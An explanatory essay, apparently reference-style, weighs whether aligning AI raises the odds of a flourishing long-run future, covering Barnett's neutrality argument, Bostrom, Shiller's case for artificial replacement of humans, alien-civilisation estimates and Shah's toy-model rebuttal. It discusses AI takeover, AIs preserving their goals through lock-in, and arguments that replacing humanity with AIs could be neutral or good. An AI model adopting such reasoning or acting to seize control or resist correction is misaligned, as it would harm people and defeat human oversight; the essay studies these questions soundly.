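# Does aligning AI raise the chances of a large, flourishing future?

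## What the claim says and what would make it true

AI alignment is the effort to make an artificial intelligence try to do what the people who build or use it want. Many people who work on it hope that intelligent life will one day spread far beyond Earth and live well there, and they fear that an AI with other aims would prevent this. People who share this hope disagree about whether alignment makes such a future more likely.

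In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an April 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett argued that alignment work has very uncertain value, and is plausibly about neutral, for someone who wants as much well-being in the universe as possible. One commenter replied that even if a great future is unlikely both with and without aligned AI, the two chances may differ, so we should ask which is higher. In June 2026 the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog guessed in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that futures run by humans in the default way would lose most of the achievable value.

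Much of the quarrel depends on what "neutral" means, and some of it on the other words.

### The terms

An AI is aligned with someone if it tries to do what they want, whether or not what they want is good. If "aligned" meant "good", there would be no need to ask whether alignment leads to a good future. An AI that helps a dictator stay in power is aligned with the dictator. An AI that tries to carry out a request but misunderstands it and does the wrong thing is also aligned, but not very competent.

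An unaligned AI is one that does not share the preferences of its makers or users, but writers use the term for very different systems. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. Barnett has a much milder case in mind. He expects AIs trained on human writing to pick up preferences that resemble human ones without matching them, and he has compared such an AI to an employee who doesn't want exactly what the employer wants but mostly behaves anyway. Two people can therefore rate the prospects of unaligned AI very differently only because they are thinking of different kinds of AI.

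A flourishing future here means a very large long-run future that contains a great amount of what makes lives go well. The people who care most about getting one tend to be total utilitarians, or close to it. Total utilitarians think the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever has it. On this view, a trillion people with 5 units of well-being each are better than a billion with 100 each, because five trillion is more than a hundred billion. Hedonistic utilitarians count every conscious being and preference utilitarians count every being with preferences, and neither group gives humans extra weight. If an AI can be happy, its happiness is added to the total in the same way as anyone else's.

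The neutrality claim applies only to the long-run total. Barnett regards alignment as clearly valuable to anyone who cares mainly about the people alive today, or about the survival of the human species for its own sake.

Expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives has an expected value of ten lives saved. Someone who reasons this way will take even a small chance of a good outcome seriously if the outcome is valuable enough, and the value of a large, flourishing future is among the largest anyone has tried to calculate.

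### Astronomical waste, and why an AI is not an asteroid

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many lives the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, could hold. He put it at roughly 10¹³ stars. Very advanced technology might get 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷ per second or fewer. The supercluster could therefore support 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once. From this, Bostrom put the loss at about 10³⁸ lives for every century that people delay settling the supercluster, or some 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a simulated mind has a life to lose, his more cautious estimate counts only biological humans, at ten billion per star, and still comes to more than ten trillion lives a second.

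Bostrom thought this was a reason for care rather than hurry, because galaxies last for billions of years, while nothing people do now is likely to move the date of settlement by more than years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing the risk of never settling the galaxies by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that a utilitarian should put reducing existential risk before everything else. An existential risk, in his sense, is the risk of an event that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

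You don't have to be a strict utilitarian to accept Bostrom's argument. Someone who values friendship, noble character or beauty would reach much the same conclusion, as long as they don't discount one person's good because many other happy people exist or because it lies far in the future. Bostrom added that even these conditions can be relaxed a little without changing the conclusion.

Later writers have used his phrase more loosely. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite it as a reason to care about the long-term future typically mean the value lost if expansion fails or goes wrong, rather than if it starts late. Their usual example is an asteroid that kills everybody.

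An asteroid that killed everyone would leave no humans to expand into space, though Bostrom allowed in a footnote that civilisations from elsewhere might eventually reach some of the stars. An AI that displaced humanity might itself go on to build, travel and multiply, so the universe need not stay empty, even though humans would lose their place and perhaps their lives. Barnett holds that people who apply Bostrom's argument to AI confuse existential risk with the replacement of humans by another form of life. He still thinks human extinction would be a tragedy, mainly because everyone alive at the time would die, a reason that doesn't depend on the size of the future.

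Bostrom's definition leaves room for the distinction because it refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", and an AI civilisation that began on Earth arguably fits that description as well as a human one does. An AI takeover, in which AIs seize control from people against the law or their makers' intentions, is therefore an existential catastrophe in his sense if the civilisation that follows achieves far less than it could have, not merely because humans lose. The shortfall could be drastic, for example if AIs turned a supercluster of galaxies into paperclips and left nobody to benefit. But anyone arguing that a takeover would lead to such a shortfall has to say what the AIs would be like and what they would do with the stars, which isn't necessary when arguing that an asteroid would cause an existential catastrophe.

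### The claim as a formula

Write F for a flourishing future, A for the case in which people build aligned AI, and U for the case in which the AI they build is unaligned. P(F|A) is the probability of F given A. If A and U between them cover all the possibilities, then

P(F) = P(A) × P(F|A) + P(U) × P(F|U).

Raising the chance of aligned AI by some amount d takes the same amount off the chance of unaligned AI, so P(F) changes by

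d × [P(F|A) − P(F|U)].

For an asteroid, the term corresponding to P(F|U) is close to zero, so the bracket is roughly the chance that surviving humans would create a great future. We have to estimate P(F|U) separately for AI.

Suppose the chance of a flourishing future is 2% if AI is aligned and 0.2% if it isn't. Flourishing is unlikely in both cases, but it is ten times as likely with aligned AI. The difference is 1.8 percentage points, so raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% lifts the overall chance of flourishing from 1.1% to 1.28%, a gain of 0.18 points. At Bostrom's exchange rate between probability and delay, that gain is worth a delay of more than 1.8 million years. This sounds absurd, but a total utilitarian who accepts his estimate of the stakes has to accept conclusions of this kind.

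Other pairs of numbers give other answers:

| Chance of F with aligned AI | Chance of F with unaligned AI | Change in P(F) from ten more points of alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | +0.18 points |
| 2% | 2% | none |
| 0.2% | 2% | −0.18 points |
| 50% | 45% | +0.5 points |

The gain from alignment depends on the difference between the two chances, not their ratio. Alignment therefore does more good in the bottom row, where the chances are 50% and 45%, than in the top row, where one chance is ten times the other.

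A small P(F|A) does limit how much alignment can help. If P(F|A) is 2%, taking alignment from impossible to certain would add at most two percentage points to P(F). A larger gain would require changing something besides alignment, as the commenter also urged.

The formula is a simplification. It omits futures without advanced AI, which would need their own term. It also leaves out any effect of alignment work beyond changing the probability of A. Research that fails to align an AI may still give it gentler aims than it would otherwise have had, which would raise P(F|U). In that case the work would do some good even if the bracket were zero.

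### Three things "neutral" can mean

The simplest reading is that P(F|A) = P(F|U), which makes the bracket zero. This reading is clear but crude, because it treats F as all or nothing. It ignores how good the flourishing futures are and what happens in the others.

A total utilitarian should care more about expected value than about the chance of a flourishing future, F. Let V be the total value of the future and E(V|A) its expected value given aligned AI. The effect of alignment is then d × [E(V|A) − E(V|U)], and neutrality means that the bracket is zero. Alignment can change the expected value without changing the chance of F. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100 and has a 2% chance with either kind of AI, and that in the other 98% of cases the future is worth 1 with aligned AI and nothing with unaligned AI. The expected values are then 2.98 and 2, so alignment is well worth having.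 If the ordinary aligned future is instead worth −1, because people carry some cruel practice with them into space, the expected value with aligned AI drops to 1.02 and unaligned AI is better. The chance of F can also differ while the expected value stays the same. A 2% chance of a future worth 100 and a 0.2% chance of one worth 1,000 both have an expected value of 2, if everything else is worth nothing.

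On the remaining reading, neutrality is about what we know. One future may be much better than the other, but nobody can tell which. Barnett's summary of the total utilitarian position, "unclear value, plausibly approximately neutral", mixes this reading with the one about expected value. Elsewhere in the essay he leans towards uncertainty, saying that alignment could be net good or net bad and that he sees no strong reason to think good is more likely. He told the commenter that he was suspending judgement and did not consider the choice literally a coin flip, and that a reader might reasonably put the odds nearer 60–40.

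Claiming not to know whether alignment helps is more modest than claiming that P(F|A) and P(F|U) are equal, and harder to refute. But it justifies neutrality about whether to back alignment only if the possible gains and losses balance in both size and likelihood. Someone might think P(F|A) is equally likely to be 1.8 points higher than P(F|U) or 0.2 points lower. They don't know whether alignment helps, but the average effect is +0.8 points, so on average they should back it. Gains and losses of the same size also don't balance if the odds are 60–40.

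The word "approximately" is also a problem, because even a tiny difference between the two chances matters at these stakes. If they differ by only a hundredth of a percentage point, raising the chance of alignment by ten points adds a thousandth of a point to P(F), which by Bostrom's reckoning is worth about ten thousand years of delay. No one can estimate the prospects of an AI civilisation to within a hundredth of a point. So anyone who takes the astronomical stakes at face value should find little reassurance in the two chances being roughly equal, and would do better to say that they don't know whether alignment raises or lowers P(F).

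### What would have to be true

Two separate quantities are rarely equal by accident, so a claim that they are equal needs a reason. One possible reason is that aligned and unaligned AIs would end up with much the same spread of values. Their values could still differ, as long as a strong wish to create great numbers of good lives was about as common, and had about as much power behind it, in both cases. For example, if people or AIs with that wish control one in fifty aligned futures and one in fifty unaligned futures, the two probabilities are equal however much the other futures differ. Barnett finds something like this plausible, since few humans are total utilitarians and AIs learn their concepts of value from humans.

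Similar values would not be enough for a hedonistic utilitarian, who also needs the inhabitants of both futures to be conscious. People with aligned AI would presumably use it for nearly all their work, so most of the minds in their future might be artificial too. Doubt about whether machines can feel anything would then lower the estimated value of both futures, though not necessarily by the same amount.

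Aligned and unaligned civilisations could also produce equally good futures even if their values had nothing in common, provided that most of the value in the future arises whoever is in charge. Such value is incidental, a side effect of agents pursuing other goals, as when the workers in a vast industry happen to enjoy their lives. Deliberate value is value that an agent set out to create. Suppose each civilisation produces 10 units of incidental value, and the aligned one adds 1 unit of deliberate value while the unaligned one adds none. The totals are 11 and 10, which is close enough to neutral for most purposes. If the aligned civilisation instead adds 1,000 units of deliberate value and the unaligned one adds 100, the totals are 1,010 and 110, even though the incidental value hasn't changed. Anyone who argues for neutrality on the basis of incidental value is therefore also assuming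 either that agents who aim at value don't produce very much more of it than agents who don't, or that both civilisations would aim at it equally.

Someone who accepts neither of these assumptions can still argue from ignorance that the two futures are equal, but only if the ignorance is symmetric. For each story in which alignment helps, there would have to be another, equally likely and with as much at stake, in which it hurts. Barnett asks those who believe that alignment makes a conscious future more likely to prove it rather than assume it. That is fair, but anyone who says the two futures are equal also has to prove it, and the question should stay open until one side does. Even a single weak reason to expect more from one kind of AI would break the symmetry, unless there is an equally good reason on the other side.

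## The case that alignment makes no clear difference

In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Barnett argues that the reasons to expect more value from aligned AI are weak, and that there are about equally strong reasons to expect more from unaligned AI. His argument has four premises.

1. Total utilitarianism is not partial to human preferences, and AIs would probably get much of what they want whether or not humans want the same things.
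2. Unaligned AIs would probably be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and most theories explain it by kinds of information processing that machines could share.
3. Unaligned AIs would learn human concepts of value. Developers train aligned and unaligned AIs on much the same human data, so an AI that misses human preferences would probably still land somewhere near them.
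4. Few people are total utilitarians, and many have intuitions that go against the view. Most would rather leave wild habitats alone than intervene to help the animals that live there.
5. So a total utilitarian has no strong reason to expect more from aligned AI than from unaligned AI.

The first premise shows only that matching human preferences isn't good in itself. Alignment might still be good for its effects. Barnett considers whether aligned AIs might be more likely to be conscious, or more likely to want to create more conscious beings.

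He uses premises 2 and 3 to argue against the idea that aligned AIs are more likely to be conscious. If any sufficiently sophisticated mind is conscious, and aligned and unaligned AIs start from similar training, alignment shouldn't much affect whether an AI is conscious. Preference utilitarians can skip this step because their view doesn't require consciousness.

Barnett finds it more plausible that aligned AIs would want to create conscious beings. Some humans want a universe full of happy beings, so an AI that shared human preferences would presumably give that wish some weight. But he thinks few people have this wish and that many other preferences compete with it. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to use them, for example by raising animals for meat. He also expects people with aligned AI to spend most of their resources on themselves and their families.

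Barnett thinks the rarity of utilitarians among humans helps the case for unaligned AI. In the discussion under his essay, he draws a comparison with building pyramids. Humans aren't very keen on building pyramids, so it wouldn't be surprising if another intelligent species were just as keen, or keener. He thinks "create lots of good experiences" is a similarly simple aim, which conscious AIs might well come up with for themselves. The comparison shows that AIs would need only a little interest in this aim to match humans, but not that they would have any, since another species might have no interest in pyramids at all.

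Barnett mainly compares what humans would consume with what AIs would consume. If an AI makes itself happy for purely selfish reasons, a utilitarian should count that happiness just as much as if an altruist had created it. Some readers thought Barnett was claiming that most of the value in either future would come from AIs that feel something while they work. He said he found this plausible in some scenarios but did not want his argument to rest on it.

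Barnett also acknowledged that hedonistic utilitarians should favour alignment if it makes a conscious future considerably more likely, and that much of his argument fails if unaligned AIs are very likely to be less utilitarian than humans.

### Three moral views

Barnett considers three moral views and finds the value of alignment unclear only under total utilitarianism. His table also covers the value of delaying advanced AI, which people often propose as a way to gain time for alignment research.

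| Moral view | What matters most | Value of alignment | Value of delaying advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism about the long run | Filling the cosmos with happy beings | Unclear, plausibly about neutral | Unclear, and plausibly neutral if the purpose is alignment |
| Preserving the human species | The survival of humanity | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Clearly positive if AI poses any non-negligible risk to the species |
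| Concern for people alive now or soon | Better lives for those people | Clearly positive in almost any scenario | Probably negative if the risk of extinction or something as bad is below one in three |

Alignment is good on the last two views because nearly everyone wants to go on living. An AI that shared this preference would try to keep people alive, which would preserve the species. The benefit to people alive now is even more direct, since an AI that shared their goals would also help them become richer and healthier.

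The last two views can still conflict. Someone who cares most about the species might accept delaying a cure for ageing by a century, even though billions of people would die as a result, if the delay lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. Someone who cares about the people alive today would think that a terrible choice. Barnett is drawn to total utilitarianism and to concern for present people. He rejects preserving the species as an aim in itself, because it implies that an AI civilisation could not, even in principle, be as valuable as a human one.

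The one-in-three figure depends on a model by the economist Chad Jones, who asked how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for the growth that AI might bring. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption stops improving a life. With logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being however rich you already are, so huge economic growth can justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being is instead k − 1/c, where c is consumption and k is a constant, it can never rise above k. Even infinite consumption then adds little to a life that is already comfortable, so people should accept much less risk.

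Jones found an exception. If AI also cures diseases and lengthens lives, people are risking years of life to gain more of them, and large risks can become acceptable again even when extra consumption is worth little. So Barnett's threshold needs either logarithmic utility or a big gain in lifespan. He thinks such a gain is plausible, and points out that people who expect AI to be powerful enough to kill everyone can hardly dismiss the possibility that it could transform medicine.

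Barnett still generally supports useful alignment work, although he opposes most calls to pause AI. If alignment's long-run effects really cancel out, anyone who gives some weight to both people alive today and the long run should support it too, because it benefits living people. Barnett doesn't claim that the odds are exactly even, and he allows that a reader might put them nearer 60–40.

### When replacement would be an improvement

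The philosopher Derek Shiller went much further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that once people can design artificial creatures that live significantly better lives than humans and use resources more efficiently, humanity should arrange its own extinction and leave its resources to them.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, love and creativity, and that it will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, irrational bias and bodies that decay with age.

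Shiller then needs a reason to care about which beings come to exist. If a government keeps burning coal, different people will meet and have different children than if it had stopped. The people who later suffer from the warming will therefore owe their existence to the policy that caused it. As long as their lives are worth living, it's hard to say that the policy made any of them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by making the future so much worse. Shiller infers that this must be wrong because we would be choosing a future with less well-being over one with more, whoever lives in it. If so, we also have a reason to choose a better future when we would give up comparatively little for it, even if different beings will enjoy it.

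Shiller argues that human lives fall well short of the best possible lives, and that the land, energy and materials that support them could support better ones. He considers whether we could improve humans instead, but thinks it would be easier to start afresh with artificial creatures than to repair bodies and minds that nobody designed for repair. Even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. He grants that some struggle may make a life more meaningful, but replies that designers could give artificial creatures whatever struggles are good for them. He answers those who value humanity for the sake of diversity by saying that artificial minds could vary far more than human ones, and that a small human community could remain.

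Shiller's proposal rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out over generations as people had fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. People would keep any right they have to natural children. He says replacement would be the "good and decent thing" to do, but doesn't insist that it is a duty. He also invites readers who can't accept the conclusion to treat it as a reason to reject one of his assumptions.

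A neutral total utilitarian would see no clear gain in replacing humans with AIs, while Shiller sees a very large one. But his utopia is an aligned future, in which people succeed in building the AIs they want and then decide to hand over the world. His creatures live well because their designers chose their traits and got what they chose. An AI that didn't turn out as its makers intended might be miserable or cruel, and his argument gives no reason to prefer it to a human. Anyone he convinces should therefore want people to learn how to give an AI the character they intend, which is a large part of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

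Ideas like these alarm some critics. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, describes a large fraction of the people involved in AI development as utilitarians or close to it, and warns that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. Neither Shiller's reasoning nor Barnett's supports taking that risk. Shiller requires consent and careful design. If Barnett is right, letting AIs replace people would certainly harm everyone alive, for no clear long-run gain. He does accept sizeable risks, but only to bring wealth and longer lives to people who already exist.

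### If values drift anyway

Alignment might also make little difference in the long run because it only delays a shift away from human values. Estimates of astronomical stakes usually assume a lock-in, an event after which some set of values or distribution of power becomes effectively permanent. Without one, values will presumably keep changing as they always have. The first advanced AIs might share human preferences while their successors a thousand generations later do not. Humans might survive as a small group in a civilisation that no longer shares their values.

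This route to neutrality requires only that values change enough for the starting point to stop mattering, whether or not unaligned AIs resemble humans. Suppose a civilisation with good values has a 1% chance of losing them each century, and one with bad values has a 0.1% chance of acquiring good ones. In the long run, either civilisation will have good values about 9% of the time. The gap between their chances of having good values is still 33 percentage points after 10,000 years, but less than two thousandths of a point after 100,000. If every century is equally important, starting with good values is worth about 91 extra centuries of good values in total, which is long by human standards but a tiny fraction of a future that lasts billions of years.

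Barnett made a related argument in the comments on his essay. Utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural force 500 or 1,000 years ago, which suggests to him that later generations of humans could abandon it even without AI. He concludes that people who fear AIs will have the wrong values should be almost as worried about their great-grandchildren's values. In his view, the present generation has to choose between being replaced by later humans and being replaced by AIs. If later humans won't share our values either, the best way to preserve those values may be to keep alive the people who hold them now, which leads back to concern for people alive today.

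Critics have compared the drift argument to telling a ten-year-old girl who is about to be hit by a car that her life isn't at stake, because she'll be a different person in twenty years. Defenders reply that humanity is more like a woman of ninety, who will die of something else soon if the car misses her. Which comparison fits depends on how long good values would last after people solved alignment, and that depends mostly on whether there will be a lock-in.

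Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* treats lock-in within our lifetimes as a serious possibility. Advanced AI makes lock-in easier to imagine, because AIs that control most of the world's computing power and weapons, and that act to preserve their goals, could stop rivals from changing much. Sceptics answer that lock-in sounded more likely when people pictured a single AI with one fixed goal and no competitors. With many AIs under constant pressure to adapt, the goals of some might drift even if others opposed it.

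The drift argument makes alignment neutral for the long run only if lock-in is almost impossible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that values become permanent soon after people build advanced AI, and a 90% chance that drift eventually erases alignment's effects. Alignment then keeps a tenth of the long-run importance it would have if lock-in were certain, which is still an astronomical amount. Treating lock-in as almost impossible is overconfident, because it requires near certainty about the next few thousand years of politics and technology.

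Values that change because people learn more or become richer also differ from values that change because an AI has seized control. People might endorse much of the first kind of change on reflection. To the extent that drift is a loss, preventing it is a further task, which aligned AI could help with. But a worldwide regime strict enough to prevent cultural, biological and artificial evolution could be worse than the drift it was meant to stop.

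### If someone else would use the stars

The possibility of aliens suggests a different kind of neutrality. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025) opens a series of online posts about whether humanity settling space matters for the universe as a whole. The Civ-Saturation Hypothesis is that other space-faring civilisations would eventually claim most of the resources that humanity's civilisation would have claimed. The Civ-Similarity Hypothesis is that humanity's civilisation would, in expectation, produce about as much value per unit of resources as the others. Together they make up the Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, which is that little is lost if humanity never creates a space-faring civilisation.

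A later post in the series puts the share that others would recover at 84% or more. The calculation starts from existing estimates of how common space-faring civilisations are. Let D be their density, L(D) the likelihood of a universe with that density, and M(D) the share of humanity's resources that nobody else would reach in such a universe. M is close to 1 if civilisations are very rare and close to 0 if they are common. Finally, let R(D) be the weight that a decision-maker should give to each universe because of how much a decision can affect there. Then

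share lost without humanity = Σ L(D) × R(D) × M(D) ÷ Σ L(D) × R(D).

A conservative estimate that Lukas Finnveden made in 2019 gives a lost share of 36%, so others would recover 64%. Tristan Cook's 2022 estimate, which the series prefers, gives a loss of 16% and a recovery of 84%. The 16% comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, as he didn't publish the number itself.

The weights R(D) depend on decision theory. Causal decision theorists judge an act by its effects, while evidential decision theorists judge it by what it would be evidence for, which can include things it doesn't cause. A large enough universe may contain distant, exact copies of you who face the same choice and make it the same way. The series assumes a mild form of evidential decision theory, in which you count the effects of your exact copies' choices along with your own, but not those of anyone who is merely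 similar to you.

A simplified case shows how much this matters. Imagine two equally likely universes. In the empty one, a single copy of humanity can claim 100 units of resources that nobody else would ever reach. In the crowded one, each of 100 copies can claim 10 units, and other civilisations would take 9 of those 10 if that copy didn't expand. If you count only your own effects, the universes have weights of 100 and 10, and the average share that others would recover is 9 ÷ 110, or about 8%. If you count the copies as well, the facts about the universes stay the same, but the weights become 100 and 1,000 and the share rises to 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 82%.

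The real estimates change in the same way. Without the copies, the recovered share is at most 1% on Finnveden's figures and at most 50% on Cook's, and both are probably lower. The effect of the copies has a limit, because people who see no aliens become rarer as civilisations become more common. Still, the 84% depends as much on a disputed theory of choice as on astronomy. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks it more likely that we are alone in the part of the universe we can affect.

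Other considerations change the estimate less. It may be too low, because Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years, long enough for a new intelligent species to evolve and settle space if humans die out. But some stars will burn out before anyone reaches them. The series' rough allowance for this lowers the estimate from 84% to about 79%.

The case for similarity is more speculative. The series argues that humans shouldn't assume they are special, because nobody knows how a civilisation's ancestry affects what it does millions of years later. It adds that only certain kinds of beings are likely to settle space. Their ancestors would have had to evolve on a suitable planet, outcompete other species, cooperate in large groups and develop advanced technology before their rivals did, and these shared pressures might give them similar values. From this, the series guesses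 that other civilisations would produce 95–99% as much value per unit of resources as humanity's, then uses 90% to be cautious. Multiplying 84% by 90% gives about 75%, so only about a quarter of the value of humanity's civilisation would be lost if it never existed.

A guess as high as 95% is hard to justify by ignorance alone. Brian Tomasik, a writer on the risks of future suffering, thinks it plausible that humans are unusually compassionate and that a random replacement would be less so, though he says a species like bonobos might do better. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argue that what we would value after reflection probably depends partly on human culture and human brains, so we should expect to prefer a future that humans shape. Both reasons are weak, but they favour humans, and even a modest difference would lower the guess well below 95%.

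The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis is about whether humanity's civilisation exists, so even if it is true, it doesn't by itself show that alignment is neutral. The series doesn't draw that conclusion either. It recommends less work on nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and more on making humanity's civilisation a good one if it exists. Concluding that alignment is neutral would also require treating an unaligned AI as one more civilisation whose far future nobody can predict. The argument from ignorance extends naturally to this case, but the argument from selection doesn't carry over so easily, because an AI built by humans hasn't been through the same evolution as an alien species.

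If unaligned AIs would produce little of value, the existence of aliens makes an AI takeover worse than human extinction from another cause. A virus that kills everyone leaves the stars free for others, but an expanding AI may claim them first and keep them. Suppose that humans with aligned AI would create 1 unit of value, that others would recover 84% of the resources and use them equally well, and that an unaligned AI would create nothing. The loss is then 0.16 from extinction by virus and 1 from an AI takeover, more than six times as much. If others would recover 64%, the conservative figure, the takeover is nearly three times as bad. If half of the other civilisations also lose control to AIs that create nothing, the loss from extinction rises to 0.58 on the 84% figure, and a takeover is still considerably worse.

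The danger depends on the AI being able and willing to expand. An AI might destroy humanity but not survive for long itself, or it might have no interest in space. The series suggests training early AIs to prefer not to settle other stars, and removing that preference later if they prove to be safely under human control. If alignment failed, there would then still be room for other civilisations. But if unaligned AIs would do nearly as well as humans, as Barnett thinks possible, this precaution would waste any stars that aliens never reached.

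## The case that alignment raises the chances

Barnett accepts that some people already want a universe full of good lives, and his critics build on this. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher who replied to the essay at length, found it "pretty wild" to expect total utilitarian values to do better under unaligned AIs than under humans. He argued that nobody knows what unaligned AIs would value, while some humans are known to be total utilitarians. He supported the argument with a toy model.

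### Shah's toy model

In a simple model, a mind with human moral concepts could have any of a million values. Humans hold 1,000 of them, including yours, which could be total utilitarianism. An AI aligned with humans gives each of those 1,000 equal weight, so yours gets 1/1,000.

An unaligned AI holds S values, picked at random from the same list. The chance that yours is among them is S/1,000,000. If it is, it gets a weight of 1/S, and if it isn't, it gets nothing. The expected weight is therefore

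(S ÷ 1,000,000) × (1 ÷ S) = 1 ÷ 1,000,000.

The number of values an unaligned AI holds doesn't change how much weight your value gets on average. If the AI holds a single value, there is a one-in-a-million chance that it devotes everything to yours. If it holds all million values, it certainly includes yours, but gives it only a millionth of the weight. Aligned AI does a thousand times better on average in both cases.

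The model makes two assumptions that are very favorable to Barnett's view, that the unaligned AI has only values that make sense in human terms and that only a minority of humans favor utilitarianism. Even so, a value that few people hold has much better prospects than one that will probably be missing altogether.

The result depends on knowing that humans hold your value. If you didn't know this, and had to treat human values as another random thousand from the list, your value would have an expected weight of one in a million under aligned AI too. Shah offered the model to show why anyone who has values should dislike redrawing them at random, all else being equal, but he added that all else would not be equal in any real case.

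Barnett rejects the assumption that the AI's values are a random draw. Let p be the chance that they include yours. If the AI holds S values, the expected weight on yours is p/S. If it holds 1,000 values, as humans do, it gives yours p times as much weight as humans would, in expectation. A random draw makes p one in a thousand. If p were a half, unaligned AI would do half as well as aligned AI. If the AI also held only 100 values, it would do five times as well as aligned AI.

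Another assumption in the model is that a future run on anyone else's values is worth nothing to you. Suppose instead that it is worth a tenth as much as one run on yours. The aligned future is then worth 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.1009, and the unaligned one is worth just over 0.1. The absolute gap has hardly changed, but aligned AI is now less than 1% better instead of a thousand times better.

### Grandchildren and aliens

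Barnett replied by comparing AIs to later generations of humans, whose values are also drawn anew. He rejected two objections to this comparison. The first is that human moral values are innate, which he considers a bold claim with little evidence. The second is that we have already observed many human generations, but he thinks the recent arrival of utilitarianism makes that record less reassuring.

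Shah agreed that drift could be bad. He wouldn't want future people in charge of the reachable universe if they thought that the only glory was in war and that they had a duty to enslave their enemies. But he expects his values to resemble those of future humans more than those of unaligned AIs, because he shares much more background with the humans. This doesn't require values to be innate, since some may suit many human cultures without suiting a culture of AIs.

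Suppose that in the toy model each value has a 90% chance of surviving from one generation to the next. The next generation would then give your value an expected weight of 0.0009, still 900 times what the unaligned AI would give it. But if losses continue at that rate and nobody rediscovers a lost value, the advantage is gone after about 66 generations, or less than two thousand years. So a shared background is a good reply for the near future but a poor one for the next million years, unless something slows the drift. Shah thinks an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly improve AI, might do so by letting people choose their culture and values much more deliberately than before.

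Barnett also pointed out that a change can replace the values of people alive today without being bad for utilitarianism. His examples were genetic engineering, uploading human minds to computers, and a conscious alien species about as intelligent as humans arriving through a portal. Shah was fairly relaxed about the first two, because he would expect the resulting people to still share most of his values. The aliens worried him less than superintelligent unaligned AI but more than human-level unaligned AI, because humans would have less control over the aliens than over human-level AI. He said he had barely thought about these cases.

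Someone can therefore be open to strange new people and still think alignment matters, if they believe unaligned AIs would be less likely than those people to share their values.

### Why any humans are utilitarians

Barnett used the comparison with pyramids to argue that a simple aim might occur to many kinds of mind. Shah replied that we should first ask why any humans are utilitarians. If the main reason is that utilitarianism is easy to express in concepts that humans and AIs share, he would agree with Barnett. But he thinks it matters that humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and AIs might not.

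Shah gave a reason why AIs might not feel pleasure and pain. A brain thinks and learns at the same time and in the same place, and these feelings seem to help it learn. Developers usually train an AI by gradient descent, which measures how wrong the AI's outputs are and adjusts its internal settings to reduce the error. The AI doesn't receive the error as an input, so it has nothing to experience as pain. Evolved minds may have needed feelings to solve a problem that AI designers don't have. Shah gave something along these lines a 20% chance of being right, and called the number very made-up.

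Barnett thinks AIs will probably feel pleasure and pain, and will at least be able to model what others feel, since this is useful. He doubts that sharing those feelings matters much, because explicit utilitarianism seems to him, anecdotally, more common among autistic people, who are often described as sharing others' feelings less. Shah answered that nearly all humans share others' feelings to some degree, so comparing humans with each other tells us little about minds that don't share them at all. Shah's answer seems right, and Barnett's anecdote was already weak evidence.

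A goal's simplicity does little to explain why anyone would pursue it. "Write down as many prime numbers as possible" is at least as simple as "create lots of good experiences", but hardly anyone devotes their life to it. People who want to create good experiences usually know from experience what a good one is like, and care about others having them. A conscious AI might come to want this in the same way. An AI that had learned about happiness only from human writing would need some other reason to pursue it.

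Shah also turned several of Barnett's arguments around:

| Barnett's suggestion | Shah's reversal |
|---|---|
| AIs may lack the human intuitions that conflict with utilitarianism | AIs may lack the human intuitions that support it |
| AIs may care more than humans about reproducing, which would create larger populations | AIs may care less, since most humans have children |

The first reversal is the more damaging, because an AI with no intuitions against utilitarianism still isn't utilitarian if it has no intuitions for it. Barnett replied that the reversals aren't really symmetric and leave out his best arguments. He thinks Shah overestimates how alien AIs will be, since developers train them on human writing and then shape them to act in human-compatible ways. He guessed that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was already more utilitarian than the average person.

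Barnett and Shah turned out to disagree about what counts as unaligned. Barnett's unaligned AI is what he expects developers to build without special effort from alignment researchers. He assumes that they would still use methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that score well. Shah said that if the AIs turned out kind for this reason, he might agree with Barnett, but he would say people had been fairly successful at alignment. In the toy model, ordinary commercial training might already raise p well above one in a thousand. That would be good news about the future and would leave less for further alignment research to add, but it wouldn't show that making AIs share human values had been useless.

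By the end, Shah and Barnett disagreed less than the length of their exchange suggests. Shah agreed that alignment's value to a total utilitarian is very uncertain, and said it could plausibly be negative. Barnett put the chance that it is negative above 30%, and perhaps above 40%.

### Fragile value

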